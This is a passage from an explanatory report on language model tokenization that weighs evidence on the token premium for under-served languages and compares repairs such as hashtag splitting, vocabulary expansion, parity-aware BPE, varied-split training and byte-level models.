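Scarce training data could also explain the correlation. If a language is rare on the web, the tokenizer learns few tokens for it and the model learns little about it. High fertility would then accompany low accuracy even if splitting did no harm. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge this and did not try to separate the two explanations.

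Somide found no such correlation for GPT-4o. Across 15 African languages, the correlation between relative tokens per word and average accuracy on three tests was 0.04.

| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English | GPT-4o's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.54 | 74.4% |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 69.1% |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 63.2% |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 59.3% |
| Lingala | 1.48 | 45.2% |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 37.0% |

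Amharic is split far more than Wolof, but GPT-4o is much more accurate in Amharic. Somide attributes this to the model having seen more Amharic text in training. That is plausible, though the study did not measure how much training text each language had.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lundin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, and none of its five slopes was significant after the correction. Their strongest results came from other models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Phi-4. With only 15 or 16 languages, neither study could reliably detect a modest effect.

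Ovcharov compared seven models on a single language, using 347 questions on Ukrainian grammar and spelling. Models with lower fertility tended to score higher (rank correlation −0.43), but seven models are too few to rule out chance, and they differed in much more than their tokenizers.

Two of the models in Lundin and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, share a tokenizer. V3 averaged 54.0% in the African languages, and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, averaged 67.1%. Their English scores were almost the same, at 88.4% and 90.0%. The gap between English and the African languages was therefore about 34 points for V3 and 23 for R1, even though both models split the text the same way. Better training and reasoning could close at least a third of V3's gap.

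The tokenizer may still cause part of the gap. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* found that tokenizer quality helps explain why multilingual models do worse than models built for one language. Ghosh and Jyothi found that models tolerate unusual splits less well in many other languages than in English. But fertility did not significantly predict accuracy in Altıntaş and colleagues' controlled experiment.

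A high premium can also reduce accuracy indirectly, because a training budget set in tokens then covers less content. This matters mainly for languages with plenty of text. For a language like Shan, training may use up all the available text before it reaches the token budget.

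## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

Changing the text before it reaches the tokenizer takes the least effort, and removing the tokenizer altogether takes the most. Changing the vocabulary or the way the model is trained falls in between. Changes to the text work with any existing model but often discard information. The other repairs keep the information but require more training.

### Replacing handles and links with placeholders

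Nguyen and colleagues prepared tweets for BERTweet by replacing every handle with @USER, every link with HTTPURL, and each emoji with its name in words. A short program can do this, and the placeholders halve the length of the invented post about sourdough.

These experiments establish no gain except shorter input. Nguyen and colleagues used the same placeholders for every model they compared, so their scores don't show whether the placeholders raised or lowered accuracy.

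After the replacement, a question to @marlowfenn is identical to the same question to a government ministry, and a link to a newspaper is identical to a link to a phishing page, so no later step can recover the difference.

Some developers therefore keep part of the information. For *TimeLMs*, a series of Twitter models, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) replaced all handles except those of verified users. *Team Alex at CLEF CheckThat! 2020* (2020) describes a system that picks out tweets worth fact-checking. Its developers kept the handles of influential people and organizations because a speaker's status might affect whether a claim is worth checking. They still replaced every link because they expected a classifier to have trouble telling addresses apart.

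Najafi and Varol (2023), in *TurkishBERTweet*, kept more of the original text. They replaced each link with the linked site's name between a pair of tags, so the input still shows that there was a link and which site it led to, but not which page. They tagged hashtags the same way and kept their text. For privacy, they replaced handles and email addresses completely.

The tags did not produce a clear gain in accuracy. Najafi and Varol trained their model on 894 million Turkish tweets and also built its 100,000-token vocabulary from tweets. They compared it with BERTurk, a model trained on general Turkish text, on six sentiment datasets and one hate-speech dataset. With the better of two ways of adapting the models to each task, BERTurk scored slightly higher on six of the seven. Najafi and Varol report that their model did best on datasets left out of its task training. But the two models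 differ in too many ways to credit either result to the tags.

### Splitting hashtags into words

A program can put the spaces back into a hashtag instead of hiding it, so that #sourdoughsunday becomes "sourdough sunday". The tokenizer can then use its normal tokens for both words. Finding the right places for the spaces is difficult. A string of r characters has 2^(r−1) possible splits, because each gap between characters either gets a space or doesn't. The 15 letters of "sourdoughsunday" have 2^14 = 16,384 possible splits.

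Most hashtag-splitting programs use a language model to rank the possible splits. Rodrigues, Inuzuka and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-shot hashtag segmentation for multilingual sentiment analysis*, insert one space at a time, score each result with GPT-2 and keep the best 20 for the next round. BERT then rescores the leading candidates. Maddela, Xu and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2019), in *Multi-task Pairwise Neural Ranking for Hashtag Segmentation*, take ten candidates from a simpler language model trained on 1.1 billion tweets. A small neural network then compares the candidates in pairs, using clues such as word frequency and whether a candidate is the title of a Wikipedia article.

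This approach has trouble with new words. Çelebi and Özgür explain in *Segmenting Hashtags and Analyzing Their Grammatical Structure* that a language model will rank a wrong split made of known words above the correct split if the correct one contains an unknown word. The rest of the tweet can help. If a tweet with #nationalwineday also contains "wine", a program can look for that word in the hashtag.

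Maddela and colleagues' program split 92.4% of their test hashtags correctly, compared with 98.6% for people. *HashSet* (Kodali, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2022) then tested the two programs on 1,901 newly collected hashtags, mostly from India, and on several older sets. The table shows how often each program's first choice was correct.

| Set of hashtags | Maddela and colleagues' program | Rodrigues and colleagues' program |
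|---|---|---|
| BOUN | 81.6% | 83.7% |
| STAN, small | 82.8% | 80.1% |
| STAN, large | 63.8% | 72.2% |
| HashSet (new) | 41.9% | 56.7% |

Both programs did much worse on the new hashtags. The absolute figures may be too low, because both programs also did worse in Kodali and colleagues' runs than in their developers' own tests. For example, Maddela and colleagues reported 92.4% for their program on the large STAN set, while Kodali and colleagues got 63.8% with it on the same set. The new set is also harder by design, since it leaves out hashtags with a capital at the start of each word.

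The two programs were hardly more likely to get a hashtag wrong if it contained a name. Kodali and colleagues blame names for most of the errors because about 77% of the hashtags that each program got wrong contained one, but so did 74% of all the hashtags in the set. Words from other languages look like a bigger problem. They appeared in 12% of the hashtags, but in 18% of one program's errors and 34% of the other's.

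Capital letters make hashtags much easier to split. In a sample of 20,000 hashtags with capitals, Rodrigues and colleagues' program split 72.5% correctly, but only 47.4% after Kodali and colleagues converted the same hashtags to lower case. A rule that cuts before each capital needs no language model, and more than 40% of the hashtags Kodali and colleagues collected had such capitals. They found few mistakes like splitting #CostofViraatvacation into "Costof" and "Viraatvacation".

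Correct splits are useful only if they improve a later task. Maddela and colleagues tested whether they help a classifier label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The table covers the 3,384 tweets in which their program split at least one hashtag. Average recall is the share of each class's tweets that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over the three classes.

| Treatment of hashtags | Average recall |
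|---|---|
| Removed | 60.2% |
| Left as written | 61.7% |
| # removed, hashtag left as one word | 62.3% |
| # removed, hashtag split into words | 64.3% |

Splitting hashtags added 2 points, but overall accuracy stayed at 58.6%. Over the full test set of 12,284 tweets, recall rose by only 0.5 points. The classifier in this test relied partly on a list of positive and negative words, which can't match a word inside an unsplit hashtag. A model with a subword tokenizer might gain even less, because the tokenizer already separates some of those words.

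Results in other languages are mixed. Rodrigues and colleagues split the hashtags in tweets, translated the tweets into English and classified their sentiment. With the best classifier for each language, F1 rose from 73.1 to 76.4 in Arabic but fell from 85.0 to 83.9 in Spanish and from 56.0 to 54.1 in Hindi.

Splitting can also remove meaning. A slogan such as #ItsComingHome becomes an ordinary phrase without its # sign. Models with a token for each popular hashtag were much better at predicting a tweet's country.

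### Building a vocabulary from posts

A tokenizer trained on tweets splits slang and hashtags into fewer pieces. But using one usually means training a new model, because an existing model's embeddings were learned for its old tokens. Training BERTweet took about four weeks on eight GPUs.

The tokenizer itself seems to contribute little to accuracy. In Wegmann and colleagues' controlled experiment, models did almost as well with a Wikipedia tokenizer as with a Twitter one.

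Loureiro and colleagues tried a method that takes less compute. They kept RoBERTa's general-purpose tokenizer and continued training the model on 124 million tweets. This raised its average score on the seven TweetEval tasks from 61.3 to 66.2, compared with 67.9 for BERTweet.

BERTweet's lead comes from a single task, irony detection, on which it scored 82.1 to the adapted RoBERTa's 64.5. Loureiro and colleagues suspect that BERTweet had an unfair advantage. The task's ironic tweets were found by searching for the hashtag #irony, and BERTweet's training data, which comes partly from the same period, may have included those tweets with the hashtag still attached. On the other six tasks, the adapted RoBERTa averages 66.4 and BERTweet 65.5. A model without a Twitter vocabulary can therefore do well on tweets if it trains on enough of them.

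### Adding tokens to an existing model

Developers can also add tokens to a model's vocabulary without training a new model from scratch. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) explains that each new token needs a new row in both the input embedding table and the output layer that scores possible next tokens. If each row has 4,000 numbers, adding 25,600 tokens means adding 25,600 × 4,000 × 2, or about 205 million numbers, all of which still need to be trained.

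The starting values of the new tokens' embeddings affect how much further training the model needs. A simple choice is the average of all existing embeddings, which *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) uses for Amharic and Tigrinya. Averaging keeps the new embeddings within the range of existing ones, but every new token starts with the same embedding, so the model can't distinguish them until it is trained further.

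A better method uses the pieces that the old tokenizer would have produced. If a new token t used to split into pieces s(1) to s(n), its starting embedding is

e(t) = w(1) × e(s(1)) + … + w(n) × e(s(n)),

where the weights w add up to 1. Suppose that developers add a token for "griezmann", which one tokenizer splits into gr|ie|zman|n. With equal weights, each piece counts for a quarter. With weights based on length, "zman" counts for 4/9, "gr" and "ie" for 2/9 each, and "n" for 1/9. *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025) uses the equal-weight version to add shopping vocabulary to a model, and then continues training all the model's parameters.

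In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 ways of choosing the starting values, using Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. Only 1.2% of the model's 131,072 tokens contained Devanagari characters, so they added 25,600 Hindi tokens. This lowered fertility in Hindi from 1.95 to 1.25, so the same text took 36% fewer tokens.

Methods that combined the embeddings of the old pieces worked best. For the input table, Joshi and colleagues got the best results by averaging the embeddings with equal weights, then stretching the resulting vector to the length typical of existing Hindi tokens' embeddings. They stretched it because averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter one. For the output layer, the best method used weights based on the length of each piece.

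This method was compared with the default in Hugging Face's software, which starts every new token very close to the overall average. The best method reached a similar loss in less than a sixth of the training steps. After 500 steps, it was more accurate on a test of Hindi knowledge than the default was after 3,500. At about 8.4 million tokens per step, that is roughly 4 billion training tokens compared with 29 billion.

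These results come from comparing different starting points for the same extended model. They show how to add tokens with little compute, but not that the extended model understands Hindi better than the original did. The best starting point is also hard to pick in advance, because the method with the lowest loss before training was often not the best after it. Joshi and colleagues recommend training each candidate for 50 steps and then choosing.

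Averaging the pieces ignores their order and much of the model's information about the whole word. Two newer methods use the model's own ability to recombine pieces. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "Layla", split into L|ay|la. The model represents "Lay" in its first layer and the full name in its fifth. The paper's method takes the last piece's hidden state from the first layer that represents the whole word, converts it into an embedding and uses that as the new token's starting value.

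In *Token Distillation*, Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) train a new token's input embedding directly, adjusting it until the model's internal representations with the single token resemble those it produced with the original pieces. They report better results than strong alternatives across a wide range of open models.

Both methods need a model that has already learned the word. They could give "Layla" a useful embedding, but they would have little to transfer for a handle absent from the model's training data. A token for such a handle could also end up under-trained, like SolidGoldMagikarp, because it would appear so rarely in further training.

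### Why added tokens age

A new token is useful only while people keep writing the string it stands for. Popular hashtags change so quickly that many tokens added for them would soon take up space in the vocabulary without being used.

Loureiro and colleagues measured this ageing with pseudo-perplexity. They hid each token of a tweet in turn and recorded how well the model predicted it from the rest. Lower scores are better. The model they trained on tweets up to early 2020 scored 4.52 on tweets from that quarter and 5.14 on tweets from late 2021, an increase of almost 14%. Models typically got about 10% worse after one year.

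One remedy was to continue training the model every three months on 4.2 million new tweets, with the same tokenizer. By the end of 2021, the updated model scored 4.46 on the newest tweets, 13% better than the early-2020 model. The same updates improved the score on early-2020 tweets by only about 1%, so the benefit came mostly from training on recent tweets rather than on more tweets.

Regular training can thus repair much of the ageing without adding tokens, but developers need a continuing supply of posts and have to test a new version of the model every few months. Those who also want shorter sequences can update part of the vocabulary at the same time, as Amba Hombaiah and colleagues did with their yearly Twitter models.

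### Sharing the vocabulary between languages

For languages with a high token premium, developers can change how BPE chooses its merges. Ordinary BPE favours the languages with the most text. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, propose a version that helps the worst-served language at every step:

1. Split translations of the same sentences with the current tokenizer, and find the language that needs the most tokens.
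2. Count neighbouring pairs in that language's training text only, and merge the most frequent pair.
3. Apply the merge to the text in every language.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary is full.

Suppose the sentences currently take 1,000 tokens in English, 1,900 in Yoruba and 2,600 in Hindi. The algorithm chooses merges from the Hindi text until Hindi no longer takes the most tokens, then chooses them from the Yoruba text. The first step requires only a small set of translations, and the much larger training text doesn't have to be translated. Once the vocabulary is complete, the tokenizer splits text the same way as any other BPE tokenizer.

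Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality between languages with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if every language needs the same number of tokens and rises as the numbers become more unequal. Their method lowered it by up to 89%. If one language needs three times as many tokens as another, the Gini coefficient for the pair is 0.25. An 89% reduction would bring it to about 0.03, which means the first language would need about 1.1 times as many tokens as the second.

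The method slightly increased the total number of tokens across all languages. On 12 multilingual tests, models trained with the new tokenizers did about as well as those trained with ordinary BPE. The repair lets some languages use fewer tokens but doesn't make models noticeably better at them. Other controlled experiments also found a weak link between fertility and accuracy.

Developers who don't want to favour small languages so strongly can use ordinary BPE for the first part of the vocabulary and the new rule for the rest. Another variant limits how often the algorithm can pick the same language. Without that limit, it could keep picking a language that no longer benefits from more merges, for example because every word is already a single token.

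A new tokenizer generally requires training a new model, which is its main drawback. A company already planning to train a model can switch tokenizers at little extra expense. For an existing model, adding tokens is more practical.

### Training on varied splits

Another repair is to keep the vocabulary unchanged and train the model on several splits of the same text. The oldest version, subword regularization, samples splits using the probabilities of a Unigram tokenizer. BPE-dropout, from 2020, varies the splits in BPE by randomly skipping merges.

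The toy BPE tokenizer from earlier normally splits "newest" into new|est. If it skips the merge of "ne" and "w", it produces ne|w|est. If it skips the merge of "e" and "s", it can't build "est" and produces new|e|s|t. A model trained on all three splits may learn that they spell the same word.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested newer versions of this idea. One, StochasTok, repeatedly picks a token at random and splits it into two smaller ones. It can't produce every split. For example, it can't turn "revolution" into re|vol|ution if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore developed Uniform-K, which chooses with equal probability among all splits with a given number of extra cuts.

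Researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, then tested it with the default splits and with random ones.

| Splits used in fine-tuning | Extra cuts per token | Accuracy with default splits | Change with random splits, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
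| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

One extra cut for every two tokens was enough to remove almost all of the loss, and accuracy with the default splits did not fall. The difference between ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with Uniform-K was even larger when the researchers searched for the splits most likely to mislead the model. With those splits, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, while the Uniform-K model's fell only to 69.6%.

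After training, the model takes no more compute to run than before, because it can use the default splits. Training itself takes more compute, since at 0.5 extra cuts per token, a passage of 100 tokens becomes 150. Steger and colleagues also split each of their 10,000 training examples in ten different ways.

In a very small model with 50 million parameters, varying the splits only during the initial training gave mild protection, and varying them during fine-tuning as well gave much more. Steger and colleagues also put ten examples with varied splits into the prompt of a larger Llama model, without any training. Accuracy on the questions about letters, when randomly split, rose from 72.3% to as much as 80.7%, but the gains on general knowledge and reasoning tests were mostly small.

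Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on varied splits of English text alone also made models more robust in other languages, although they got the best overall results by deliberately sampling diverse splits.

It is less clear how much this repair would help with social-media posts. The experiments changed how correctly spelled text was split, which ordinary chatbot users can't do. Typing errors also produce unusual splits, so some of the benefit may carry over to them. However, the tokenizer will still split a new handle into the same pieces as before, and training on other splits won't teach the model whose handle it is.

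### Reading bytes or learning where to cut

The most radical repair is to drop the fixed subword vocabulary. Google's ByT5, from 2021, reads bytes instead, so it has no unknown tokens and no subword vocabulary to go out of date, but its input is much longer. The invented sourdough post takes 72 bytes, compared with 22 hypothetical subword tokens, so attention would take about 11 times as much computation (72² / 22²).

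Newer designs shorten the sequence inside the model. CANINE, a Google encoder also from 2021, takes single characters as input and combines every four positions into one before its main layers. The 72 characters of the example post would become 18 positions, fewer than the original 22 tokens. But the groups are arbitrary and can span two words.

The Byte Latent Transformer, introduced by Meta researchers in 2024, divides text into groups of bytes that vary in length. A small model predicts each byte from the ones before it, and a new group starts wherever the next byte is hard to predict. In a URL, most of "https://www." would probably fall into a few long groups, while a random code would break into many short ones. The large model therefore uses more of its computation on the unpredictable parts.

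H-Net, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Cartesia AI introduced in 2025, learns where to split text as part of its main training. Training can move a boundary if that helps the model predict text better. With BPE, a separate program has to fix the boundaries in advance.

Both designs performed well in their developers' tests. Meta's models, with up to 8 billion parameters, matched the performance of a Llama 3 design trained with the same computation. Meta's researchers could also cut the computation needed to run the model by up to half, with a small loss in accuracy. On a reasoning test with deliberately corrupted text, their model scored about 8 points higher on average than a subword model trained on the same data. H-Net's developers reported that a version with two levels of grouping matched a subword model twice its size.

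Models that read plain bytes do less well in independent comparisons. Wang and colleagues' subword models performed better than byte models given the same amount of training computation. In other experiments, reading characters or bytes protected models only partly or not at all against unusual spelling.

None of these designs has displaced subwords in widely used models. In 2025, Foroutan and colleagues described subwords as the dominant approach, and in April 2026 Steger and colleagues still called them the most common. Switching would mean training a new model and adapting the software that runs it, which is hard to justify while subword models remain competitive.

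### Matching the repair to the task

The best repair depends mainly on whether a task needs the exact string or only its general meaning. A topic classifier can usually work without a link's path, but a phishing detector needs it.

| Task | Repair to try first | Main cost | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic detection | Continue training on recent posts, and split hashtags at capital letters | Regular retraining, and some slogans lose their meaning | Deleting hashtags |
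| Moderation | Continue training on recent posts from the communities affected, with placeholders for links and private users' handles | Collecting and labelling new posts, and losing evidence about who is targeted | Correcting slang and unusual spellings |
| Link checking | Keep the full address, and add a character-level network to a subword classifier | More computation for each address | Placeholders for links |
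| Multilingual use | Choose a model with a low token premium for the language, or add tokens to an existing one. For a new model, use parity-aware BPE | Further training for added tokens, and slightly more tokens overall with parity-aware BPE | Judging a tokenizer by the size of its vocabulary |
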